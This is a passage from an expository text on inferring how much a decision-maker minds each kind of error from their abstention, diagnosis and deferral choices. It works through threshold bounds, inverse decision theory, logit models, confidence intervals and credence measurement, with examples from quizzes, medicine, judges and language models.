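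An experimenter who cares about the ratio can instead divide the range of ratios into two parts that span the same factor. Between 19 and 99 the dividing point is √(19 × 99), or about 43, so she should next ask a question on which Ana's credence is 0.977, not the halfway point of 0.97. Starting from a range of 1/100 to 100, seven questions are enough to bring the top of the range to within 10% of the bottom. It is harder to know that Ana's credence is 0.977 and not 0.985, a difference that alone would change the ratio from about 43 to 66.

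Abstentions alone cannot set an upper limit on the ratio. Suppose one of the jurors who claimed to need complete certainty acquits when she puts the probability of guilt at 0.99. Her ratio is then at least 99. If she acquits at 0.999, it is at least 999, but no number of acquittals can show that it is infinite. A single conviction at 0.95 would show that it is at most 19.

### Inverse decision theory

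An observer often cannot choose the questions and can study only the decisions people happen to face. In *inverse decision theory*, the observer infers the losses from the decisions and the probabilities, whereas ordinary decision theory is used to find the best decision from the probabilities and losses.

The method comes from medicine, where losses are hard to specify because they combine money with patients' health. In *Inverse decision theory* (2006), Swartz, Cox and colleagues took an accepted treatment strategy and asked which losses would make it the best one. They studied the standard care for precancerous lesions of the cervix, in which a woman has a Pap smear, then an examination called a colposcopy if the smear is positive, then a biopsy if the colposcopy is positive. Doctors treat her only if the biopsy is also positive. In an earlier analysis of data on 624 women, *Using Inverse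 Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (2004), the same group calculated that skipping the biopsy would be better if the net harm of treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the additional cost of the biopsy. So if doctors are right to order the biopsy, the harm must be at least 1.4 times the cost. This is the same kind of bound as Ana's, but it comes from a policy rather than from one person's choice.

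The inference holds only if the policy is a good one. The 2006 analysis found evidence that it was. But in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia*, Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) found that standard care was probably not optimal, and that giving every woman with a positive smear a confirmatory biopsy would be better. They point out that the method is still useful in that case, because one can calculate the losses that would justify the policy and ask whether anyone could reasonably hold them. However, those losses are no longer evidence of what doctors value.

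*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gave the first statistical analysis of how many decisions such an inference needs. Its running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose her loss is 3 for treating a healthy patient, 0 for sending a healthy patient home, 1 for treating a sick patient (because of side effects), and 10 for sending a sick patient home.

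The loss for a sick patient is at least 1 whatever the doctor does, so we can subtract 1 from both entries for sick patients without changing which decision is better. This leaves 3 for needless treatment and 9 for a missed heart attack. Dividing both by their sum, 12, changes only the unit and gives 0.25 and 0.75. These add up to 1, so either one determines the other. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any four losses can be reduced to one number in this way, provided that the right decision is always better than the wrong one. Here that number is 0.25, the probability of a heart attack above which the doctor should treat. It is therefore the threshold t, and her cost ratio is 1/3.

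The observer sees a random sample of the doctor's patients and her decision about each. In the simplest version, the observer also knows each patient's probability of a heart attack given everything the doctor saw, and the doctor treats a patient exactly when this probability reaches her threshold. The method will therefore give the wrong cost if she is miscalibrated or inconsistent.

### How many decisions are enough?

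Suppose we want an estimate within ε of the true threshold, and accept a probability δ of missing it. It is enough to see one decision at a credence no more than ε above the threshold and another no more than ε below. The person acts in the first case and holds back in the second, which traps the threshold between them. Let d be the density of credences near the threshold, so that a random case falls into each of these two narrow bands with a probability of at least dε. The probability that m cases all miss one of the bands is at most (1 − dε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−mdε). If that is at most δ/2 for each band, the probability of missing either is at most δ. Solving for m gives the first of Laidlaw and Russell's results:

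m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (dε).

If Ana's quiz questions produce every credence from 0 to 1 equally often, d is 1. An observer then needs at most 74 decisions to estimate her threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. For a threshold of 0.75, that margin corresponds to cost ratios from 2.33 to 4, the same range that two well-chosen decisions gave earlier. A margin of 0.01 requires 369 random decisions, compared with six in the adaptive search. A margin of 0.05 also requires 369 if credences near the threshold are only a fifth as common.

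Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Two people with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 make the same decision in every case except those with a credence between the two, so nobody can tell them apart until such a case turns up. The resulting lower limit on the number of decisions has the same form, ln(1/(2δ))/(8dε), but it comes to only about 6 in the example with 74 decisions. The theory therefore describes how the required number grows more precisely than it gives the number itself.

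If every credence is 0 or 1, d is zero and no amount of data helps. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has shown to be healthy, and nearly everyone would convict a defendant who has confessed and faces irrefutable evidence. People make the same decisions in cases like these however bad they think each of the two errors is. This is why Laidlaw and Russell conclude that uncertainty makes preferences easier to learn.

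But uncertainty helps only if the person's credence is near her threshold. If Ana's credence were 0.5 in every answer, she would be very uncertain, but her decisions would show only whether her cost ratio was above or below 1. Someone with a threshold of 0.95 reveals most when she is almost sure of her answer.

### Imperfect decision-makers

People do not always use all the information they have. An emergency doctor under pressure may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose that, of the patients with a certain pair of readings, a quarter have a 90% chance of a heart attack according to their full records, and the rest have a 10% chance. The doctor can't distinguish them, so to her each has a 30% chance. If she treats them all, an observer with the full records sees her treating patients who have a 10% chance and concludes that her cost ratio is at most 0.11, when the correct bound,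 based on the 30% chance, is 0.43.

If the observer knows which information she used, they can correct for this by calculating the probabilities from that information alone. Laidlaw and Russell show that the same number of decisions is then enough. Their proof assumes that a higher cost of acting wrongly can only turn decisions to act into decisions not to act, which is true of anyone who applies a threshold to a fixed set of facts.

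Inferring the cost is harder if the observer doesn't know what the doctor looked at. The observer then has to work out which facts she used as well as her threshold, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the margin of error can take four times as many. The number also depends on how varied the possible decision rules are. The result also assumes that a small change in her cost ratio makes only a small change in how closely a wrong theory of what she looked at can match her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this assumption fails and the cost cannot be recovered at all.

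In all these cases, the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever facts she considers. If we assume only that her decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, which might be more realistic, her cost ratio may be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. In Ana's quiz, for example, the rules set a threshold of 0.75. If she answers everything above 0.7 instead, and all credences are equally common, she scores on average 0.005 points less per question than she could, or one point less in 200 questions. Yet an observer who assumes her decisions are optimal would infer a cost ratio of 2.33 instead of 3. Mistakes near the threshold do little harm, so a person can pursue her goals almost perfectly and still mislead an observer about what they are.

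### Testing for a single cost ratio

So far we have assumed that Ana has one cost ratio, but her decisions can contradict this. Suppose she abstains at a credence of 0.8 and answers at 0.7. Abstaining at 0.8 implies a ratio of at least 4, and answering at 0.7 implies a ratio of at most 2.33, so no single ratio fits both decisions. In general, one fixed ratio can explain a set of decisions only if the person never abstained at a higher credence than one at which she answered. We call a pair of decisions that breaks this rule a crossing.

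The test requires less information than the bounds do, because it depends only on the order of the credences. If we overestimate all of Ana's credences by ten percentage points, every bound we calculate will be wrong, but her decisions will contain the same crossings. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that we have measured her credences correctly.

Passing means little if there are few decisions. Someone who tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to answer will pass three times out of four with two questions at different credences. With n such questions, n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns contain no crossing, so the coin-tosser passes about 19% of the time with five questions and 1% with ten. A person who answers everything always passes, whatever her reasons.

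The adaptive search can never produce a crossing. Each new question lies between the highest credence at which the person has abstained and the lowest at which she has answered, so either response is consistent with her earlier ones. The search would yield a threshold to two decimal places even for the coin-tosser. An experimenter who uses it should therefore add some questions outside that interval, where a consistent person's decisions are already predictable.

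A crossing shows that some part of the description is wrong, but doesn't identify which part. Ana may mind errors about medicine more than errors about geography, so that each subject has its own ratio. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating the threshold separately for different groups of cases, for example to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. But if we divide the decisions finely enough, every crossing disappears, because each question can have its own ratio.

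Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves a version of this point for decisions outside the laboratory. He studies New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, given the risk that they will not return to court. If any characteristic of a defendant may affect how much the judge minds an error, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs and some set of costs. To test the judges, he had to assume that certain characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. He then compared defendants who were alike in the characteristics that might affect the costs, and looked for judges who had released higher-risk defendants while detaining lower-risk ones. Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, so he used the nearly random assignment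 of judges to cases to calculate the highest possible rate. Even when he assumed that rate, at least 20% of the judges failed the test.

Rambachan attributes these reversals to mistaken predictions, since the judges reacted too little to differences in risk. That conclusion depends on his assumption about which characteristics affect how bad a judge considers each error. If a judge also thinks it worse to detain a person with a family or a job, some of the reversals could reflect her values instead.

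A crossing may also be a slip, especially if the two credences are close together. Abstaining at 0.95 and answering at 0.5 is harder to reconcile with any stable aversion to error. Language models without special training in such decisions often get them wrong even when told what each error costs, according to *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). Because a single crossing, even a slip, leaves no ratio that satisfies the strict bounds, studies such as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead look for the costs that best fit the decisions.

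## How is the cost estimated when choices are inconsistent?

Suppose Ana usually leaves a question blank when her credence is low and answers when it is high, but occasionally does the opposite. The strict bounds on her cost ratio then contradict each other, but we can still learn a lot from her decisions about how much she minds errors. To do so, we can assume that she chooses the better option more often the larger its advantage, rather than every time.

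The *random utility model* accounts for inconsistent choices by giving each option a value with two parts. The observer can calculate one part, here the expected value, while the other is random and changes from one decision to the next. The person chooses the option with the higher total. The Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on Daniel McFadden, the economist who turned the model into a standard statistical tool, traces it to work by the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959). In the psychological interpretation, choices are random, but McFadden assumed that each person's choice is fully determined and used the random part to represent what the observer doesn't know about people and their options.

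### From noise to a curve

Ana's answer is worth pG − (1 − p)L plus a random amount u₁, and a blank is worth 0 plus a random amount u₀. She answers when

pG − (1 − p)L + u₁ > u₀,

so the probability that she answers is the probability that u₀ − u₁ is less than pG − (1 − p)L. To calculate it we need a distribution for the random amounts. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, uses the extreme value distribution. With a noise scale of s, each random amount is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/s)). The difference between two independent amounts of this kind has a simpler distribution, the logistic, and is below x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/s)). Putting the expected value of answering in place of x gives

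P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[pG − (1 − p)L]/s)).

The expected value can also be written as −L + (G + L)p, so

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁p))), where b₀ = −L/s and b₁ = (G + L)/s.

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Ana's credence. Given a list of credences and decisions, a logistic regression finds the b₀ and b₁ that make those decisions most probable. The curve crosses one half where b₀ + b₁p = 0, which is at p = −b₀/b₁. Substituting the definitions turns this into L/(G + L), the threshold from the noiseless rule. And since b₀ + b₁ = G/s, the cost ratio is

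L/G = −b₀ / (b₀ + b₁).

The credence at which Ana answers half the time is her *indifference point*. If both random amounts come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger, so she answers half the time when the two expected values are equal. Replacing the extreme value distribution with another would therefore change the shape of the curve on either side of the indifference point, but not the point's position.

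### A worked example

Ana takes a quiz of 100 questions, 20 at each of five credences.

| Credence | Questions answered, of 20 | Share answered | Odds of answering | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 25% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

The strict bounds contradict each other here. Her two answers at 0.5 imply a cost ratio of at most 1, but her two blanks at 0.9 imply a ratio of at least 9.

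In the logistic model, the logarithm of the odds of answering is a linear function of credence, b₀ + b₁p. Ana's odds triple with each 0.1 increase in credence, so their logarithm rises by ln 3, or about 1.099, and the slope b₁ is 1.099/0.1, or about 10.99. The line passes through 0 at a credence of 0.7, so b₀ is −0.7 × 10.99, or about −7.69. The threshold is 7.69/10.99, or about 0.70, and the cost ratio is 7.69/(10.99 − 7.69), or about 2.33. The shares in this example were invented to lie exactly on the curve. Real shares would scatter around it, and the regression would find the closest fit.

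The point where the curve crosses one half determines the estimated cost ratio, and the slope measures how sharply Ana's decisions change around that threshold. Ben takes the same quiz with the same credences and answers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 of the questions at the five levels. His slope is only about 2.02, but his curve also crosses one half at 0.70, so his estimated cost ratio is 2.33, the same as Ana's. Ana goes from answering a quarter of the time to three quarters as her credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8. For the same change, Ben's credence would need to rise from about 0.16 to more than 1, so no credence is high enough to make him answer three quarters of the time.

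*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve to describe when models abstain, and calls the inverse of its slope the "policy temperature". Ana's policy temperature is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.49.

A slope may be shallow because Ben is careless, because errors in his measured credences flattened the curve, or because an observer pooled decisions from people who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose one person answers whenever her credence is above 0.6 and another whenever hers is above 0.8. If we pool their decisions, the share answered is 0 below 0.6, a half between 0.6 and 0.8, and 1 above that. If we fitted a logistic curve to these data, we would infer one noisy person with a threshold of about 0.7 and a cost ratio of 2.33, although the actual ratios are 1.5 and 4. The mixed logit model allows for such differences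 by averaging over groups that each have their own curve. Fitting each person separately is simpler if there are enough decisions.

With language models, we can identify one source of noise exactly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random from a probability distribution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that when a model must reply with a single token, such as A or B, its choice follows a random utility model with extreme value noise. The tokens' internal scores act as the values, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, acts as the noise scale. A researcher with access to the scores can therefore read the values directly, whereas a person's values would have to be estimated.

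But noise also comes from sources other than sampling. Kumaran and colleagues had most of their models always output the most probable token, which removes sampling randomness, and abstention still changed gradually with confidence. Much of the apparent noise in that experiment must therefore come from differences between questions that the confidence measure missed. This is McFadden's interpretation of the random part rather than the psychologists'.

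### Why only ratios can be recovered

The regression estimates only b₀ and b₁, which are not enough to determine G, L and s separately. Ana's curve fits a gain of 1, a loss of 2.33 and a noise scale of 0.30 just as well as a gain of 10, a loss of 23.3 and a noise scale of 3.0, because multiplying all three by the same factor leaves b₀ and b₁ unchanged. So a steep curve may mean that the stakes are high or that the noise is small. Heiss, in an article for users of the statistics program Stata, notes that the probabilities in random utility models generally stay the same when a constant is added to every option's value, or when all the values, including their random parts, are multiplied by a constant.

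Researchers usually handle this by setting the noise scale to 1. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that the scale still exists even though the data can't identify it, which matters when someone applies the model in a new setting. With s set to 1, Ana's fitted loss is 7.69 and her fitted gain is 3.30, while Ben's are about 1.42 and 0.61. Ana's numbers are larger because her decisions are less noisy relative to the stakes, not because she minds errors more than Ben does. The ratio of loss to gain is the same for both.

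### Intervals for the cost ratio

A threshold estimated from 100 decisions is uncertain, so the cost ratio calculated from it is uncertain too. For Ana, the standard error of the threshold is about 0.023, which gives a 95% interval from 0.656 to 0.744. Because t/(1 − t) always rises with t, converting the two ends gives an interval for the cost ratio, from 1.90 to 2.91. This is also a 95% interval, because it contains the true ratio whenever the first interval contains the true threshold.

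The converted interval extends 0.43 below the estimate of 2.33 and 0.58 above it. This asymmetry grows quickly at high thresholds. For a threshold of 0.95 ± 0.03, the estimated ratio is 19 and the interval runs from 11.5 to 49. If the margin is 0.05 instead, the interval starts at 9 and has no upper limit.

A common shortcut, the *delta method*, treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the estimates and adds the same margin on both sides. It works well for Ana but poorly for Ben, whose slope is only 1.4 times its standard error. The usual alternative is Fieller's method, which tests every possible threshold t. If t is the true threshold, b₀ + b₁t is 0, so the method keeps each t for which chance could explain the difference between the estimate of b₀ + b₁t and 0. It gives the same result whether one starts from the threshold or from the cost ratio.

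| 95% interval for the cost ratio | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, applied to the ratio | 1.84 to 2.83 | 0.16 to 4.51 |
| Delta method, applied to the threshold and converted | 1.90 to 2.91 | 1.02 to 8.59 |
| Fieller's method | 1.87 to 2.97 | excludes nothing |

Fieller's method cannot rule out any ratio for Ben, because his 100 decisions are compatible with a slope of zero, and a flat curve has no indifference point. In general, Fieller's limits are finite only if the denominator, here the slope, differs significantly from zero (*Ratios*, 2007). The delta method always gives a finite interval, and its output doesn't show when the method has failed. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found in simulations that such intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should when the denominator is close to zero, even in fairly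 large samples.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the dose at which a drug works for a given share of patients. *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* estimated the dose of the anaesthetic propofol that would be enough for 95% of patients. The interval for that dose was 1.8 to 2.6 mg/kg by the delta method and 2.0 to 8.3 mg/kg by Fieller's. The researchers reported the narrower interval, partly because the upper limit of the wider one was far beyond any dose a doctor would use. That is a good reason to doubt 8.3 mg/kg, but it comes from medical knowledge rather than from the fitted curve, whose slope was only marginally significant. An observer of Ben's quiz has no comparable knowledge of which cost ratios are absurd.

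A third option is the *bootstrap*. The observer draws 100 decisions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, refits the curve and records the cost ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded ratios form the interval, which can be lopsided. If the same question appears several times under different conditions, the observer should draw whole questions, because repeated decisions about one question are not independent. *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* (Hole, 2007) tested the delta, Fieller and bootstrap methods, and a fourth, on ratios from choice models. All four were reasonably accurate in most simulations. The delta method did best on well-behaved data, and the bootstrap did better with noisy data and with models that were slightly wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to use any of the four when the slope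 is many times its standard error, and to distrust the delta method otherwise.

### Adding the option to defer

A doctor can often say that a patient is ill, say that the patient is well, or defer to someone else. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* extends the random utility model to this case with three costs: c_FP for a false positive, c_FN for a false negative and c_D for deferring. Correct diagnoses cost nothing. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected losses are

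diagnose ill: (1 − p) × c_FP,

diagnose well: p × c_FN,

defer: c_D.

Without noise, the doctor would choose the smallest. She would prefer deferring to a diagnosis of "well" when p is above c_D/c_FN, and prefer it to a diagnosis of "ill" when p is below 1 − c_D/c_FP. With noise of scale 1, the probability that she takes action a is

P(a) = exp(−loss of a) / [exp(−loss of ill) + exp(−loss of well) + exp(−loss of defer)].

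This is the *multinomial logit* model, and with two actions it reduces to the logistic curve. To fit it, we look for the three costs that make the whole set of observed decisions most probable, which means multiplying the probabilities of the individual decisions or, more conveniently, adding their logarithms:

log-likelihood = Σ ln P(action taken in case i).

Suppose that c_FP is 2, c_FN is 6 and c_D is 1, and that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill.

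| Action | Expected loss | exp(−loss) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose ill | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.247 | 0.32 |
| Diagnose well | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.165 | 0.21 |
| Defer | 1 | 0.368 | 0.47 |

If the doctor defers, this case adds ln 0.47, or about −0.75, to the log-likelihood. If deferring cost 2 instead of 1, the probability of her deferring would be only 0.25, so her decision is evidence for the lower cost. Now suppose another patient has an 80% chance of being ill, and she diagnoses them as ill. This decision is evidence for the higher cost, because its probability is 0.64 if deferring costs 1 and 0.82 if it costs 2. Multiplying the probabilities for both patients gives 0.30 for the lower cost and 0.20 for the higher, so together the two decisions still support a cost of 1. A computer repeats this comparison over many patients and combinations of costs.

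Here too, only the ratios are identifiable. The fitted costs of 2, 6 and 1 mean that a missed illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, and that deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. Costs of 20, 60 and 10 have the same ratios but would fit a much more consistent doctor, who would defer the first patient 98% of the time.

Noise in the decisions also appears to help distinguish between sets of costs that produce the same thresholds. The clinic in the first section cleared patients whose probability of disease was below 0.1, announced the disease above 0.8 and referred everyone else, and two different sets of costs explained its decisions equally well. If the clinic's decisions were noisy, the two sets would predict different curves. In the first, where a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, the switch at 0.1 is twice as steep as the switch at 0.8. In the second,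 where either error costs 35 and a referral costs 8 for an ill patient and 3 for a healthy one, it is three quarters as steep. An observer could therefore tell the two sets apart, but only by assuming that the noise is equally large at both switches. If the clinic's staff are more careful with patients who are probably ill, comparing the slopes will be misleading.

### Similar options

The multinomial logit model assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the example, the doctor diagnoses "ill" about 1.5 times as often as "well". The model implies that this ratio would stay the same if she could not defer, so the probabilities would become 0.60 and 0.40. Laidlaw and Russell rely on a similar assumption when they argue that results about choices between two options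 extend to larger sets because one can break a larger decision into pairs.

The assumption fails when two options share something that the observer hasn't measured. McFadden's example is a person choosing between one home in one community and two similar homes in another. For our doctor, "well" and "defer" may be similar because neither requires her to start treatment today. Both become more attractive on a busy afternoon, so if she could no longer defer, she might declare most of the patients she would have deferred to be well. A model that divides those patients between "well" and "ill" in fixed proportions would then predict too many diagnoses of illness. McFadden's *nested logit* model handles such cases by grouping similar options, so that their random parts can be correlated.

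In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test that compares estimates from all the options with estimates from a subset. If the assumption holds, the two should not differ systematically. For the doctor, this means estimating c_FN/c_FP once from all her decisions and once from only those in which she made a diagnosis. The main prompt in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* would allow a related comparison, since it contains two questions, first whether the language model can decide and then which diagnosis it would give if it had to. This two-step format also resembles a nested choice more than a free choice among three options.

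Language models may choose inconsistently. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve of them to choose between investments and found that adding a third option worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. Moving an option within the list could also change how much the model valued it. The order of preference was fairly stable, so these effects mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent, but an experimenter needs those decisions to locate a threshold. The experimenter can at least vary the order in which "ill", "well" and "defer" appear.

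### Checking the fit

A regression produces a cost ratio for almost any data, even data from someone who ignores her credences. To check whether the ratio describes how a person decides, we can fit the model to some of her decisions and predict the rest. The test is more demanding if we leave out a whole range of credences. For example, we might fit Ana's curve to her decisions at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and see whether it predicts how often she answers at 0.8 and 0.9.

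The predictions should also be compared with a baseline, and the simplest one always predicts the most common action. Ana answered half of her questions, so this baseline would be right 50% of the time, while the rule "answer above 0.7" matches 76 of her 100 decisions. The same rule matches only 56 of Ben's. Neither score could be much higher, because in the model even a perfect estimate of the costs can't predict the noise. A finer comparison uses the predicted probabilities. The log-likelihood of Ana's decisions is −49.4 under the fitted curve and −69.3 if we give every question a 50% chance of being answered. The difference measures how much knowing her credences improves the predictions.

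Another rival curve predicts abstention from something other than credence. Ana might leave blanks on questions that look hard, however sure she is of her answers. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared confidence with question difficulty, the availability of relevant knowledge and the content of the question as predictors of abstention. They also fitted curves that combine confidence and difficulty, so that the threshold can shift as questions get harder. If credence doesn't improve the predictions once such features are included, converting the threshold into a cost makes little sense.

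Accuracy in predicting decisions from fitted costs can be meaningless when nearly all the decisions are the same. If a doctor defers on 98 of 100 patients, a near-zero cost of deferring will match 98% of her decisions, but so will the rule "always defer", which uses no probabilities or costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports that several models deferred almost always in some settings. The paper's best match between fitted costs and ordinary decisions, 98.6% for GPT-5 Minimal on diabetes, would be weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour if the model deferred on nearly every patient.

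The estimates also become unreliable. If the doctor defers on every patient, lowering c_D always makes the data more probable, so the fitted ratio of c_D to c_FP drifts towards zero until the software stops. Her decisions support only upper bounds on the cost of deferring. If the patients' chances of illness ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, deferring costs at most a tenth as much as either error. We learn nothing about how the two errors compare, because she never chose between them. If she defers on all but two of 100 patients, the software will report a ratio of c_FN to c_FP, but it will depend almost entirely on those two patients.

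Someone who nearly always answers causes a similar problem. Suppose Carla answers 94% of questions at a credence of 0.5 and 98% at 0.9. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% at a credence of −0.47, which is impossible. The resulting cost ratio is −0.32, which would mean she prefers a wrong answer to a blank. More probably, her threshold is somewhere below 0.5 and her few blanks are slips. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and they had to reword a prompt for Gemma 3 that produced too few abstentions. Harder questions would help with Carla because she would have more reason to leave some blank.

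The regression also fails when choices are perfectly consistent. If Ana left every question below 0.7 blank and answered every question above it, a steeper curve would always fit better, so the slope would grow without limit. In that case, the strict bounds are the right summary of her decisions, and the logistic curve adds no information.

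## How can we know what the decision-maker believed?

So far we have assumed that we know Ana's credences. But an observer sees only that she wrote "Canberra", not how sure she was. A cautious person with a cost ratio of 9 and a credence of 0.95 would give that answer, and so would a bold one with a cost ratio of 1 and a credence of 0.6.

Watching more decisions doesn't solve this if the observer knows how the decision-maker ranks the questions by confidence but not her credence in any of them. Suppose Ana answers the 60 questions she is surest of and leaves the other 40 blank. If her credence at the threshold between the two groups is 0.9, her cost ratio is 9, and if it is 0.6, her ratio is 1.5. The observer can't tell which is right, because any cost ratio fits any set of decisions in which she never skips a question while answering one she is less sure of. The ratio equals the odds of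 being right at the threshold, so an observer who estimates those odds at twice their true value also estimates the ratio at twice its true value.

Economists have the same difficulty whenever people choose without knowing the outcome. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the other rejects, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines one proposer who wants only money for herself and another who cares equally about both players' payoffs, and gives each of them three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer. With $10 to divide, they would offer:

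| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer rises to $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises to $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises to $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish. If we knew that a proposer held the first or the third belief, we could tell from her offer which kind of person she was. Under the second belief, both kinds offer the same amount, so we would also need to see her play under other conditions.

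Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds this implausible in most cases. A teenager who wants to know how much college would add to her earnings has the same problem as the labour economists who study that question, who disagree about the answer. A wrong assumption can also hide a preference. If young people ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities instead. Economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s, in surveys on subjects such as job loss and future income.

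### Credence or accuracy?

Suppose Ana reports her credence in each possible answer and gives the answer only when that credence is at least 90%. The answers to which she assigns 90% are right only 70% of the time. The cost ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, if we calculate it from her credence, and 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, if we calculate it from her accuracy.

The ratio of 9 describes how Ana weighs errors, given how likely she thinks they are. She believes she is risking one error for every nine right answers, and finds that just acceptable. She is actually risking three errors for every seven right answers, which gives the ratio of 2.33. A calibrated person with a cost ratio of 2.33 would stop answering at the same actual error rate.

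Whether we should use the 9 or the 2.33 depends on the purpose. Suppose Ana learned that she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure, and her feelings about errors stayed the same. She would leave those questions blank and answer only where she is right 90% of the time. We can predict this change from the 9 but not from the 2.33. But a teacher who has to decide whether Ana's habits suit an exam with a penalty of 3 should use the 2.33, because her score depends on how often she is right, not on how sure she feels. On that exam she answers slightly too often, although she thinks she is very careful.

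The 70% must be her accuracy at the boundary, not over everything she answered. Suppose she is right 70% of the time at a credence of 0.9, 80% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99, and holds each credence equally often. Her average accuracy is about 81%, which would give a ratio of 4.2. That ratio is too high because the average includes easy questions that she would have answered under almost any penalty.

The figure of 9 also assumes that Ana acts on the credence she reports. She may know that she exaggerates, and say 90% out of habit but decide as if it were 70%. In that case, 2.33 describes her attitude to errors as well. We could find out by showing Ana her record. If she had already allowed for her overconfidence, her decisions should stay much the same. If she starts leaving the 90% questions blank, 9 was closer to her actual attitude.

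### Ways to measure credence

The simplest way to learn Ana's credence is to ask her for a probability. This is quick, but people round their answers. Someone who says "100%" may mean anything from 97% upwards, and a threshold in that range could mean any cost ratio above 32. Manski suggests letting people give a range if they have no exact probability. If Ana puts her credence between 0.7 and 0.85 and answers, her ratio is at most 5.67, the odds at the upper end. If she leaves the question blank, her ratio is at least 2.33, the odds at the lower end.

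Nothing in a plain question rewards an accurate report. A *proper scoring rule* pays people in such a way that they expect to earn most by reporting their actual credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. In one version, Ana reports r and receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if her answer is right and 1 − r² dollars if it is wrong. If her credence is p, her expected payment is

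p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p + p² − (r − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers her expected payment otherwise. If her credence is 0.8, she expects 84 cents from reporting 0.8 and 83 cents from reporting 0.9.

A difference of one cent is a weak incentive, and Ana may care more about other things. If she would be embarrassed to claim 90% and be wrong, she might pay a cent to say 80% instead. If she does this at her threshold, we infer a cost ratio of 4 from her reported 80%, although her actual credence of 90% implies 9. So the more she dislikes confident errors, the more she may understate her credence, and the lower our estimate of their cost.

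Someone who dislikes risk also has a reason to report something closer to 0.5, where the two payments are equal. An experimenter can avoid this by asking Ana whether she would rather win $10 if her answer is right or have an 80% chance of winning $10. The prize is the same, so she should pick whichever option is more likely to win. The experimenter can then vary the chance to find the point at which she switches, which is her credence.

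Instead of asking Ana for her credence, an observer can estimate it from her accuracy on similar questions. If she is right about 70 of 100 capitals, we might assign each answer a credence of 0.7. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for her accuracy runs from 0.61 to 0.79, so the odds that she is right run from 1.6 to 3.8. A larger problem is that she may know half of the capitals perfectly and be guessing at the rest, in which case 0.7 is not her credence in any of her answers. The method also assumes that she is calibrated, which is Manski's implausible assumption again.

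With a language model, an observer has three further options. The first is to read the *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. These are exact, but each applies to only one wording of the answer. If the model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", each wording has a lower probability than the answer itself. Having the model answer with a multiple-choice letter avoids this problem, as does asking it whether its answer is right and reading the probability of "yes".

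The second option is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, which is called *verbal confidence*. This needs no access to the model's internals. But the model produces the number as it produces any other text, and if it gives "95%" for most answers, the number can't distinguish between answers near the threshold.

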